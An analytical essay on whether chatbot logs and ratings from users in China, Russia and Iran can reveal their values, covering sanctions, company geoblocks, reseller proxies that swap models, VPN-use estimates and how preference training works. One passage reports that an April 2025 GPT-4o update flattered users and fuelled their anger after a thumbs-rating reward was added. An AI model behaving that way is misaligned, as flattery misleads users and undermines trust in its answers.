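# User feedback and usage data from people in authoritarian states as evidence of their values

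## What the records contain and what they would have to show

Companies that run AI chatbots keep usage data and feedback. Usage data consists of conversations, topics, counts, times and locations. Feedback is a user's judgement of an answer, given by rating it, by choosing between two answers, or indirectly in the next message. Developers use both to improve their models, and social scientists have begun to use them to study users. Some of the records come from China, Russia and Iran, where answering a pollster honestly can be risky, so researchers might turn to chatbot logs to learn what people there value. But these states block many foreign assistants (chatbots run by companies outside the user's country, such as ChatGPT or Claude), and the companies often refuse customers there. Many more people use domestic assistants, such as Doubao in China or Alice in Russia, which operate under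 the law of the user's own state.

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, could hold a record of the following invented exchange. Someone in Shiraz asks in Persian how parents can leave their daughter as much as their son, since Iranian inheritance law gives a son twice a daughter's share. The person is using a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts the request on the phone and sends it to OpenAI through a server in, say, Frankfurt. The Iranian network operator sees an encrypted connection to Frankfurt, and OpenAI sees a request from Germany. ChatGPT gives a long answer, and the person presses thumbs-down and leaves.

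This exchange is weak evidence of Iranians' values. The person asking may want equality, but a law student would type the same words, and so would a brother who wants to know what his parents are planning. The thumbs-down is also ambiguous, because the person may have objected to equal inheritance, to stiff Persian, to a mistake about the civil code, or to getting nine paragraphs when two were enough. Even if this person does care about equality, they are only one of some ninety million Iranians, and people with a working VPN may not be representative of the rest.

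### What the companies keep

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on an entire conversation if the user gives a rating such as a thumbs-down, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for Claude, under which the company stores the whole related conversation when a user rates an answer.

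Companies also show some users two answers to the same question and log which one they pick. People give feedback without meaning to when they write back to complain or correct an answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) looked for such messages in long conversations and found that most of the negative ones followed an answer that had not satisfied the user. If the person in Shiraz had typed "this is the old law" instead of pressing a button, an analyst would know far more.

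The text of conversations is the richest material, and most of it stays inside the companies. A large public exception is *WildChat*, for which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models, without an account, to anyone who agreed to have their chats collected. They gathered about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. They looked up each internet address in a location database and found that Russia (15.55%) and China (10.02%) were the largest sources after the United States, although OpenAI offered its service in neither country. Another 4.62% came from Hong Kong, but an address alone doesn't show how many of those people were across the border in Shenzhen. The 204,736 "users" are internet addresses, which several people can share and one person can change in the middle of a chat.

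A million conversations are too many for researchers to read, so they have a model sort them. *Values in the Wild* (2025) used a one-line prompt to identify the assistant's task in each conversation, then grouped the results into 6,745 narrow tasks, 458 broader ones and 30 top-level ones. Its catalogue of AI values covers values that the assistant expressed in its answers, and the users may have held quite different ones.

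People outside the company mostly see only counts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives figures for ChatGPT messages by topic, age group and region, and sorts messages into asking (seeking information), doing (wanting an output) and expressing (voicing views or feelings without requesting anything). The country ranking leaves out places where OpenAI does not operate, so it has no row for Iran. Language data could partly fill this gap. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) assigns each user the language they write in most often, but a total for Persian would mix people in Shiraz with Persian speakers in Los Angeles.

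### How a rating can change a model

Preference training means adjusting a model so that it gives more of the answers that people rated or chose. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), runs roughly like this:

1. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to give any answer a score.
3. The chatbot writes answers to many questions, and the reward model scores them.
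4. The training procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become likelier and low-scoring ones rarer.

The link between choices and scores is often the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises a response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for who chose or why. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) object in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that developers then average everyone's choices into one reward model, which erases preferences that conflict with the majority's.

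A thumbs-down doesn't compare an answer with an alternative, but developers can still turn thumbs ratings into a score. OpenAI added a reward signal based on these ratings to an update of GPT-4o in April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after the rollout. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI judged that several changes, including the thumbs signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. The small group of users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. So ratings do affect a model's behaviour, though not always in the way its developers want. Some developers now limit how they use ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot whose developers used predicted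 thumbs ratings to help rank candidate answers, but stopped training on them directly.

### Values, preferences and behaviour

A value is something a person would endorse on reflection, such as the belief that daughters deserve what sons get, or that religious law should govern a family's property. A preference, in the sense that matters for training, is narrower. It is a choice of one displayed answer over another on a particular occasion. Behaviour is what the person did, such as asking for code. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) makes much the same distinction, defining values as what people really care about and treating preferences as dependent on their current understanding of the options.

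The record from Shiraz shows a behaviour, since somebody asked about inheritance. It may partly show a preference, but nobody knows which answer the person would have liked better, and it at most implies a value.

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, often overlooks the difference between preferences and values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They trace the habit to revealed preference theory, the idea from economics that an observer can infer people's goals from what they do. Behaviour can reveal things that a questionnaire would not, as when someone pays for a VPN and takes a risk to read about a banned book. But a choice shows only how someone ranks the available options, and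 *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that even proponents of the approach concede how hard it is to infer preferences from behaviour. It must be harder still where a state and a company have already removed most of the options.

Most behaviour in the logs is also mundane. Anthropic sorts anonymised conversations with Claude by job task, and software development was the most common in every country it tracked. People in different countries can want working code and still disagree about nearly everything else.

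People can ask for the same thing explicitly and still mean different things by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed written survey answers from crowdworkers in 75 countries on how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant the opinion of experts, and some wanted the AI to voice unpopular views. These requests are very different where the government helps decide who counts as an expert, and a thumbs-up cannot show which of them a user has in mind.

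Software can produce a list of values from anyone's chats. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had an AI do this, showed people the list and the evidence for it, and studied their reactions. The person in Shiraz gets no such chance to say that the list is wrong.

### What has to be true

For the record from Shiraz to count as evidence about what Iranians value, six things have to hold at once:

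1. The person can get access to the assistant.
2. The company files the record under the right country.
3. An ordinary user wrote it, for private reasons.
4. That user wrote freely.
5. The words or the rating express a value, and not only a need.
6. The people in the data resemble the people who are absent from it.

The country label is already wrong in the example, where OpenAI sees Germany. It can also be wrong for much of a country's population. In June 2026 the Iranian technology site Digiato reported, in *آذربایجان با انتقال ترافیک اینترنت ایران در رده‌بندی جهانی مصرف ChatGPT سوم* (2026), that Azerbaijan had jumped to third place in a world ranking of ChatGPT use because Iranian internet traffic was passing through it. An analyst who relied on the country label would have mistaken Iranian use for Azerbaijani use.

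The logs also include requests from customers who are not ordinary users. State-linked operators, who work for or with a government, ask whatever their task requires. A firm may send questions in bulk to collect answers for training its own model, a practice called distillation. A reseller proxy buys access abroad and passes on requests from its paying customers, so a single account can contain requests from many unrelated people.

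Fear can also affect what the records contain. Self-censorship means leaving something unsaid or unasked because of the possible consequences. Preference falsification means stating a view one doesn't hold because expressing the true one is risky. A falsified view looks the same in a log as a sincere one, and questions that people were afraid to ask don't appear at all.

A made-up example shows how quickly the usable material shrinks. Suppose that of 1,000 records labeled "Iran", 90% really come from Iran, ordinary users wrote 90% of those, 80% of what remains is frank, and 5% of the frank records touch on a value. That leaves 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05, or about 32. A company with millions of records could tolerate that loss if it were random. It probably isn't, because fear is more likely to stop people from asking about religion and politics than about spreadsheets.

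Access and resemblance raise a different problem, which is selection bias: error that arises because the people in the data differ from the people one wants to know about. For an average or a percentage, its size is

error = (share of the population absent from the data) × (figure among those present − figure among those absent).

Suppose a tenth of a country uses a foreign assistant, and 60% of those users hold some view, compared with 40% of everyone else. An estimate based on the logs would be 60%, but the true figure is 42%, so the error is 0.9 × 20 = 18 percentage points. Collecting more conversations from the same tenth would not reduce it. The people missing from the logs may still use other AI systems. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* found that adoption of DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, was strongest in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, among other markets. Those users don't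 appear in any American company's logs unless they also use an American assistant.

### Three different barriers

Who is missing from the records depends on what keeps people out, which differs between the three countries. In China, the state blocks most foreign assistants, and the main American companies also treat the country as an unsupported region, which means their terms forbid using the service there. A Chinese user of ChatGPT or Claude has usually got past both barriers. Reaching a service that the state blocks or the company withholds, most often through a VPN, is called circumvention.

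In Russia, AI companies' own restrictions matter as well as state blocking. The Moscow Times' *Россияне начали тратить сотни миллионов на «подпольный» доступ к ИИ после блокировок* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked Russian accounts more often in the autumn of 2026, which increased demand for resellers. Some resellers keep their customers' requests and answers. The state may also be blocking access. On 7 September ChatGPT's site would not open in Russia, and BFM.ru's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026) reports that connections broke off before they reached OpenAI's servers. Access came back within hours, and the cause is suspected but not confirmed.

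Iran combines state filtering, shutdowns and American sanctions. Castro's *'Celebrating this partial restoration is not right'* (2026) covered an 88-day internet shutdown as it was ending. That shutdown alone would distort any chart of what Iranians ask about over the year, because a change in topics could reflect a change in who was still online. Gooya News' *اختلال دسترسی ایرانی‌ها به چت‌جی‌پی‌تی* (2026) reported in October that users of the ChatGPT app had begun to see a message that their country was not supported. Until then, Iran's communications ministry had routed traffic around the American restriction, and people could use the app freely. Those who continued through a VPN after that would have appeared in OpenAI's records under the country where their VPN server was located.

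## Company rules and sanctions that keep people out of the data

OpenAI was enforcing an older rule with the message that Iranian users of ChatGPT began to see in October 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* lists the places where people may use ChatGPT. As of June 2026, it omitted Iran, China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. OpenAI doesn't publish a list of excluded places, so one has to check which are missing from the supported list.

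The list of supported countries includes Saudi Arabia, Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Eritrea, so the gaps don't come from a general policy against authoritarian states. The list also includes Ukraine "with certain exceptions", presumably the areas under Russian occupation.

OpenAI lists the countries where it supports ChatGPT and its application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model. Anyone who uses either service from a country not on the list, or sells access there, risks losing their account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* adds that the company blocks customers whose payment method comes from outside the listed countries, and that travellers may have trouble logging in.

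Anthropic requires Claude users to be physically in a supported place and to have a phone number from one, according to its *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. By September 2025 the company already refused commercial customers in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Google offers the web version of its assistant, Gemini, in more than 230 countries and territories, and keeps a separate list of supported places for developers. In January 2026, neither list included mainland China or Hong Kong.

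### What American sanctions allow in Iran

Of China, Russia and Iran, only Iran is under a general American embargo, which forbids US companies to provide most goods and services there. The embargo has a large exception for the internet. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs sanctions, issued *General License D-2* in September 2022, a week after the death of Mahsa Amini in police custody set off protests across Iran. A general licence is a standing permission that anyone who meets its terms may use without applying. The US Treasury (2022) said it wanted to better equip Iranians against their government's surveillance and censorship. In 2024 OFAC moved the licence's terms, with some changes, into the sanctions regulations as section 560.540.

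The permission covers services and software "incident to the exchange of communications over the Internet". Examples include chat, email, social networks, web browsing, e-learning, automated translation, VPNs and anti-censorship tools. Software must also belong to one of the lightly controlled classes in US export law. The Iranian government may receive only services that are free and open to the public.

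OFAC issued General License D-2 two months before ChatGPT came out, and the license did not mention AI assistants. Whether a chatbot qualifies therefore depends on how one reads "incident to communications". In its guidance on the current rule, OFAC (2024) counts productivity suites and desktop publishing software as permitted, which helps the case for a chatbot that drafts letters and translates. But it does not count enterprise management software such as payroll systems, and it requires every item in a bundle to qualify separately, while a single chatbot can both translate a letter and help with payroll. The person in Shiraz who asks about inheritance also isn't communicating with anybody else, unless talking to the chatbot counts as communication.

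A company could reasonably argue that sanctions allow it to offer a free consumer chatbot in Iran, but it would be relying on its own reading of the rules. Paid access is even harder to offer, because American banks may process a permitted payment but may not debit or credit an Iranian account.

OFAC has since tightened its rules on Iran. In August and September 2026 it suspended nine other permissions, including those for personal remittances and academic exchanges. The list in OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) does not include section 560.540, so the communications exception remains in force. A company that is unsure whether it qualifies can still ask for a specific licence, which is permission for its own case. But since 10 September, OFAC has presumed that it will refuse such requests, with narrow exceptions such as a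 risk to life, under its *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). On the same day it announced a settlement of about $1.4 million with an individual who had advised an Iranian software company.

The US government has also named technology as a sector of the Iranian economy in which foreign firms risk sanctions. Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* (2026) treats this mainly as a sign of where OFAC will focus enforcement next, because OFAC already had most of the powers it needed. So the law may well permit OpenAI to serve ordinary Iranians, but a cautious lawyer would have little reason to recommend it.

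### Chinese and Russian law

China's rules, as well as its firewall, keep foreign assistants out. Qian (2026) explains in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that an AI service must file with the authorities and undergo a security assessment before it can operate legally. The rules also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". Even if OpenAI dropped its ban, it would still be illegal to offer ChatGPT there in its present form. A version that met the rules would be closer to a domestic assistant, and its logs would have the same problems.

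The state doesn't enforce these rules equally. Qian, who researches the market for resold AI access at the Oxford China Policy Lab, finds that the government isn't especially motivated to stop Chinese developers from using advanced American models. For developers who want to use Claude, Anthropic may be a bigger obstacle than the government.

In Russia, a law in force since 2015 requires companies that collect Russian citizens' personal data to keep it in databases inside the country. *Countries where ChatGPT is banned in 2026* (2026), an overview by a chatbot vendor, notes that two domestic assistants, Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT, store their data in Russia. If a foreign company did the same to operate legally there, the Russian state could more easily obtain its users' conversations, and this would change what people dare to type.

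### Anthropic's ownership rule and identity checks

The third reason for exclusion is the companies' own security policies, and Anthropic has described its policy in the most detail. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) extended Anthropic's location-based ban to organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

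Anthropic's rule therefore bars a firm in Singapore that is 60% owned by a company in Shenzhen. A firm with a 40% Chinese stake passes the majority test, though Anthropic could still refuse it if the stake brought control. The rule applies to organisations and doesn't consider individuals' nationality, so a Chinese student in Berlin may still open an account. As a result, some Chinese people abroad can be missing from the data because of who employs them, while others in the same city are included.

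In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, but only for certain uses or when its systems flag an account. Qian describes Anthropic as the first major consumer AI platform to check identity at this level. *WIRED* reported in June, in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, that Claude users in China often complained of sudden suspensions, while people there could generally keep using ChatGPT. It also quoted an Anthropic spokesperson confirming that identity verification is one of several methods the company uses against unauthorised access.

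The two companies' logs thus represent different parts of the Chinese public, and the part in Claude's logs changes whenever Anthropic enforces its rules more strictly. If casual users gave up after one suspension while professional programmers found another way in, coding would make up a larger share of Chinese conversations even though nobody's interests had changed. An analyst could test for this by following a fixed group of accounts over time. If the mix of topics stays the same within the surviving accounts but changes across all accounts, enforcement is the more likely cause.

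### What drops out of the published figures

The ten places missing from OpenAI's list have roughly 1.75 billion people, more than a fifth of humanity. OpenAI also leaves countries with too little data out of its ranking by messages per person, so a missing row in the downloaded ranking could mean either that OpenAI doesn't operate in a country or that it has too few messages from it. Filling the blanks with zeros would be a mistake, because many people in these countries do use ChatGPT.

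Even when a country has no row in the data, its people's messages may still be in the totals. Qian notes that Singapore, which has fewer people than New York City, led the world in Claude use per head in April 2026, and suspects that Chinese users partly explain this. Unless the company can identify and remove such users, it counts them under other countries instead of their own.

The omission most distorts comparisons between political systems. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people under authoritarian rule ask chatbots about politics less often than people in democracies do. The published ranking covers Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, if there is enough data, but not China, Russia or Iran. An average for authoritarian states computed from it would describe only the states that American companies are willing to serve, which may differ from the others in wealth and in how heavily they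 censor. Reweighting the remaining countries cannot correct this without outside information about the missing ones.

### Resold access

People who can't get an account can buy access through a reseller proxy, commonly called a "transfer station" in China. Customers pay in yuan, often about a tenth of the official price. Qian found that the customers include university staff and students, tech workers, companies and hobbyists.

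This trade damages the records in several ways. First, it distorts the count of users. Some resellers divide one $200 monthly subscription among several customers, and some sell to smaller resellers who divide it again. If 90 of 100 accounts belonged to one person each and the other ten to resellers with 50 customers apiece, there would be 590 people, 500 of them (85%) using resellers' accounts. An analyst who sampled accounts at random would give those 500 people only 10% of the sample. Sampling conversations instead would get the proportions about right if everyone were equally active, but the analyst would mistake the 500 people for ten extremely busy individuals with very wide interests. Resellers also rotate their accounts, so one customer may appear as several users.

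When customers reach a model through a proxy, the developer sees the proxy's address instead of theirs, so it gets the wrong location for them. It also loses most ratings, because the thumbs-up button is part of its own app and API requests normally don't come with one. The only feedback left is what people write in their next message.

Every prompt and answer passes through the reseller's server, so the reseller can keep them all. Qian reports that several Chinese developers describe these logs as the real source of profit, with cheap access serving to attract customers. Collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin circulate online, but Qian writes that organised harvesting and sale of logs "remains unverified". Qian's later claim in the same article that users' data is "demonstrably" entering other markets goes further than the evidence given for it. A researcher who is offered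 a file of "real Chinese Claude conversations" should still ask where it came from, since the people in it may never have agreed to its collection.

Resellers can also replace the model. When a customer selects Anthropic's expensive Opus, the reseller may send the request to a cheaper Claude model or to a Chinese one such as GLM or Qwen, then label the answer as Opus. The best evidence on how often this happens is *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which identified 17 proxies that academic researchers had used and tested three of them in depth. Qian's article overstates this by reporting that all 17 were audited. The tests covered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so they don't directly measure how often resellers fake Claude.

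Zhang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but about 37% through three proxies. They also ran a fingerprinting test, which measures how closely a model's answers to a fixed set of questions match those of known models. All three proxies still matched Gemini-2.5-flash, so the drop in accuracy doesn't prove that they had swapped in another model. The three agreed with the official service at nearly identical rates, on 49.57% to 49.65% of questions, which suggests a common cause. Nobody has established the cause, but it could be a shared supplier or a setting that cut the model's reasoning short.

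The fingerprints give better evidence of substitution elsewhere. The team checked 24 combinations of proxy and model, and 11 of them (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. In tests on systems whose true model was known, the method raised a false alarm 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised model would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance is unlikely to explain eleven. Two of the proxies sold "GPT-5" that behaved like GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model. In four of the eleven cases, though, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini.

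How much of this reaches a developer's logs depends on the reseller. If a small Chinese model answers the whole conversation, OpenAI never sees it. Someone in Chengdu who pays for GPT-5, asks about the seizure of farmland and gets an evasive answer from the substitute model could reasonably conclude that OpenAI censors itself for Beijing. Their anger may then turn up in an online review or a survey, where it counts against a product they never used.

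Conversations that mix answers from different models are worse, because software that talks to a model through an API usually resends the earlier part of the conversation with each new message. If a reseller has a cheap model answer the user's first message and then forwards the user's complaint about that answer to OpenAI, OpenAI's log will contain the complaint and an answer that OpenAI never produced. Anyone who mines complaints for feedback would blame the wrong model. OpenAI could catch the error by comparing the earlier answers in each request with its own records of what it sent, if it still has them.

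The overall size of the problem is unknown. Of 92 projects that used model APIs and were linked to papers from two large AI conferences in 2024, 21 (23%) relied on at least one proxy. The people running these projects had more reason than most to care which model they were using, and their rate of proxy use may not match that of ordinary users in China.

### Whether the exclusion is justified

Anthropic justifies the exclusion on the grounds that states can force companies to act for them. A firm under Chinese control may have to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services even if its staff object, and it could use Claude to build military tools or to train a rival model by distillation. If the danger comes from who controls a firm, it makes sense for the rule to cover Chinese-owned firms based in other countries too.

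This argument is convincing for firms but much weaker for individuals. A person in Shiraz has no subsidiary and no military customer, yet a ban based on location stops that person as surely as it stops an arms maker, and perhaps more surely. Qian points out that each new control has created a market for getting around it, and a determined organisation can afford to use that market. Anthropic could answer that making access more expensive still deters some misuse, and that it can't reliably tell a student from a front company. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the ordinary people it turns away are dangerous.

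The argument against excluding people in these countries is that it helps their governments censor them. American officials accepted a version of this argument in 2022, when they widened the Iran licence so that sanctions would not cut people off from tools their own government wanted to deny them. The argument also applies to feedback data. People who can't use an assistant can't rate its answers, so preference training gives their judgements no weight, and developers learn what a good answer on inheritance or military service looks like from people who live under other laws.

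Lifting the bans would only partly fix the gap in the data, because China's firewall and filing rules would remain, as would Iran's filtering and shutdowns. Absence from a company's logs can also protect people whose questions could bring a visit from the police. It is doubtful that people who use the service without leaving a record are "silenced", though the word is fair for those who can't use it at all.

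AI companies could take a middle course by making the same distinction as the sanctions rules, which let ordinary Iranians have many services but restrict what the government and sanctioned persons may receive. But the companies would need to know who each user is, and the obvious way to find out is the method Anthropic adopted in April, which is to ask for a passport and a selfie. Many people in Iran would have good reason not to send those to anyone.

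## Who gets past the blocks in China, Russia and Iran

Many people in China, Russia and Iran use foreign assistants despite the bans and identity checks. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how many, so researchers usually start with the share of people who use a VPN. That share is a rough guide, because many people install a VPN for Instagram or a game and never open a chatbot. People who buy access through a reseller may not need a VPN, and until October 2026 people in Iran could use the ChatGPT app without one.

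VPN use differs greatly between the three countries. Probably fewer than one in ten people in China get past the firewall, compared with around 40% of adults in Russia and about three quarters of internet users in Iran. Chinese users of foreign services are therefore a small minority who could differ from the public in almost any way. Iranian users are much more representative of the public when the internet works.

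### China

Earlier estimates of VPN use in China ran from 3% to 30% of internet users, too wide a range to be much help. In *Behind the Great Firewall*, Batke and Edelson (2026) narrowed it with leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells surveillance and censorship technology. In 2022 and 2023 Geedge ran a field test in Xinjiang, the north-western region where the state has sent many Uyghurs to detention camps. The company monitored the three largest networks and summarised their traffic every week. Batke and Edelson used the summaries for two of them, China Mobile and China Unicom, from January to July 2023.

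They reached their lower estimate in four steps:

1. Geedge counted the internet addresses that connected to each of a list of foreign services. Google had the most, at about 48,000 on an average day.
2. One person may open several services, so Batke and Edelson didn't add the services together. They took Google's 48,000 as the minimum number of people.
3. They assumed that the two networks carried about half of the region's traffic, so they doubled the figure and rounded it up to 100,000.
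4. The region has about 25 million people, and 100,000 is 0.4% of them.

The researchers based their upper estimate on the volume of data. Foreign traffic averaged just over 4% of all traffic crossing Xinjiang's borders, so VPNs can't have carried more than that. They conclude that the share of people there using VPNs was in the low single digits. Even if it were two or three times as high elsewhere in China, the national figure would probably still be below 10%.

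Both limits are less certain than they look. The average visitor to Google exchanged about 1.7 megabytes a day, less than a single search needs. Batke and Edelson suspect that most of these connections failed, which would mean those people hadn't got past the blocks. But Geedge could see where people were going only if they used a state-approved VPN, the kind that businesses use and the authorities can inspect. A black-market VPN hides the destination, so its users are missing from the 48,000. The 0.4% is a minimum only if these hidden users outnumber the people whose attempts failed.

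The upper limit is on the share of traffic that goes through VPNs, not the share of people who use them. If VPN users sent a fifth of their traffic through the VPN and otherwise used Chinese apps like everyone else, 20% of the population could produce 4% of the traffic. A single-digit share of the population is still the best available estimate, but traffic data alone can't rule out a higher one.

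Xinjiang is also an unusual place to measure this, because the government has punished people there severely just for having WhatsApp on their phones. Batke and Edelson think the censorship system was much the same across the country in 2023, so they attribute any difference between Xinjiang and other provinces mainly to fear. The summaries also leave out traffic that stayed inside the region. Including it would make the foreign share even smaller.

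Low use of a blocked service can reflect the difficulty of reaching it rather than a lack of interest. In late May and early June 2023, WhatsApp's user base in the data grew by several orders of magnitude. Batke and Edelson can't say why, but they suspect that a new circumvention tool or a technical change briefly let people through. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that everyone who stays behind the firewall prefers it there. Some of them would probably look much like the people in the logs if getting out were easier.

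Less is known about who gets past the firewall. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts used a survey of city residents to show that people who evaded it tended to be younger, better educated, better off and more engaged in politics. Batke and Edelson expect higher VPN use in provinces such as Zhejiang and Guangdong, where software engineers use VPNs to write and share code and can reasonably assume they will be left alone. This fits Qian's finding that resellers' customers included many university and technology workers.

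Scientists were an early example of people who got past the blocks. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for ChatGPT's characteristic wording in scientific preprints and found more of it in papers from countries where OpenAI prohibited the service, including China and Russia. One likely reason is that scientists there more often need help with their English. The finding is now mainly historical, because Chinese researchers have since gained strong domestic models. But it shows that many of a country's scientists can get past a block even when very few of its people do.

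### Microsoft's estimates of AI use

VPN surveys don't show how many people use AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which covers most countries, estimates that 16.4% of people aged 15 to 64 use it in China, 12.6% in Iran and 9.5% in Russia. These figures combine domestic and foreign assistants.

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates AI use from the share of Windows users who visit AI sites. It multiplies that share by the share of the population with a computer or tablet, then scales up for phones. Suppose 20% of a country's Windows users use AI and half of its working-age people have a computer, so 10% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phones carry as much internet traffic as computers, the paper assumes that another 10% use AI on phones. It then subtracts 1% for people who do both (10% of 10%), which leaves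 19%.

The method assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers in the same proportion as the rest of their internet use. It can't detect when most people in a country use chatbots in phone apps and hardly ever on computers. Misra and colleagues also warn that Microsoft has limited data from Russia, Iran and, in part, China.

This matters most for Iran, where the estimate rose from 10.7% in late 2025 to 12.6% in the first quarter of 2026. Most Iranians were cut off from the global internet for nearly half of that quarter. Part of the increase may come from the way Microsoft fills gaps. Where fewer users than average agree to share data, Misra and colleagues blend the country's own figure with the global average:

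blended figure = global average × (1 − a) + country's own figure × a,

where a is the country's rate of agreement divided by the global rate. If Iranians agreed to share data at a fifth of the global rate, a would be 0.2, and the global average would supply 80% of the weight. AI use rose worldwide in that quarter, so Iran's estimate could have gone up even if Iranians' own use had gone down. Microsoft doesn't give Iran's rate of agreement, so this is only a possible explanation.

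Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) also estimates DeepSeek's market share, putting it at 89% in China and 43% in Russia, with no number for Iran. The Chinese figure seems too high for a country with other large assistants such as Doubao. Microsoft's desktop data may miss people who use those assistants on phones. A high share may also include people who didn't choose DeepSeek over the alternatives. According to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026), DeepSeek was often common where it was the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones.

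### Russia

VPNs have become common in Russia. The Levada Center, an independent pollster, interviewed 1,615 adults at home in March 2025 and found that 36% used one, up 13 percentage points in a year (*Problems with access to Internet resources and using VPN*, 2025). A year later, ACF (2026), the opposition group founded by Alexei Navalny, ran a phone poll in which 13% of respondents used VPNs regularly and 27% occasionally. *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (Domańska, 2026) also puts the share at 40% or more.

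*Worse than drones* (Svetlov and Koneva, 2026) reports a lower survey figure. VPN use among Russian internet users rose from 27% to 36% between September 2025 and March 2026. About 83% of Russian adults were regular internet users in 2025, so 36% of them would be about 30% of all adults. The ACF has an obvious political interest in finding that Russians resist censorship, but its result is only slightly above what Levada had found a year earlier, before the latest blocks.

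Respondents also have reasons to deny using a VPN. In the ACF's poll 5% declined to answer, and if all of them were users the total would be 45%. Since 2025 VPN use has counted as an aggravating circumstance for some crimes. CNews' *Наличие VPN стало доводом для отправки в СИЗО* (2026) reported in October that investigators had begun to cite a VPN on a suspect's phone as grounds for custody. Surveys taken after this may show a fall in VPN use only because fewer users admit to it.

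Download counts avoid that problem but have others. Meduza's *Kommersant reports Russian users downloaded VPN apps 9.2 million times in March* (2026) describes 14 times as many downloads as a year before. Many of these were probably replacements, because half of the ACF's respondents had had trouble with a VPN, and in two thirds of those cases it had stopped working and they had to find another. The number of VPN accounts doesn't match the number of users either. TechRadar's *Kremlin's war on the global web* describes families sharing a single account and cooperatives that connect dozens of people. An AI company's logs could show all of them at the same address.

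#### Who the Russian users are

Age makes the biggest difference. In Levada's survey, 62% of people under 24 used a VPN, compared with about 16% of the oldest group. People under 24 are about 1.7 times as common among VPN users as among adults in general. Money also matters, since 45% of those who could afford durable goods used a VPN, compared with only about 23% of those who barely had enough for food.

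VPN use differs less by political view than one might expect. Levada found that 46% of people who disapproved of Putin used a VPN, compared with about 35% of those who approved. If 85 of every 100 adults approve and 15 disapprove, about 30 supporters and 7 critics use a VPN, so critics make up 19% of VPN users. Treating VPN users as representative of the whole country would then overstate disapproval by only four percentage points. The error could be much larger on a question that divides young and old, such as whether people should marry before having children. Critics who hide their opinions from an interviewer may also hide their VPN use, so the true political gap could be wider than Levada found.

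The small gap makes sense given why people use VPNs. *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making* (Kolomychenko, 2026) argues that the state turned VPNs from a niche tool into a mass product by blocking Instagram, Facebook and YouTube. In *As Kremlin Cuts Off the Internet, VPNs Become a Way of Life* (The Moscow Times, 2026), a teenager says that everyone at school had one, for gaming as well as messaging. Because people use VPNs for such ordinary purposes, an analyst shouldn't treat having one as a sign of dissent.

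A new block can still change which opinions are visible. When Russia restricted Telegram in the spring of 2026, pro-government channels lost about 40% of their views in the second half of March, while opposition channels lost 17%. Domańska attributes the difference to VPN use among opposition readers. If the two sides had started with the same number of views, the opposition's share would have risen from 50% to 58% without anyone changing their mind. A block on ChatGPT could similarly shift the topics of its Russian conversations.

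#### The 2026 campaign against VPNs

Russia began to pursue VPN users more systematically in 2026. In mid-April more than 20 Russian sites, including the state services portal, the bank Sberbank and the search company Yandex, started restricting visitors who were using a VPN. A person who uses ChatGPT at work must now turn the VPN off to pay a bill, then back on. As with Anthropic's account suspensions, casual users are probably more likely to give up than people who need an assistant for their job.

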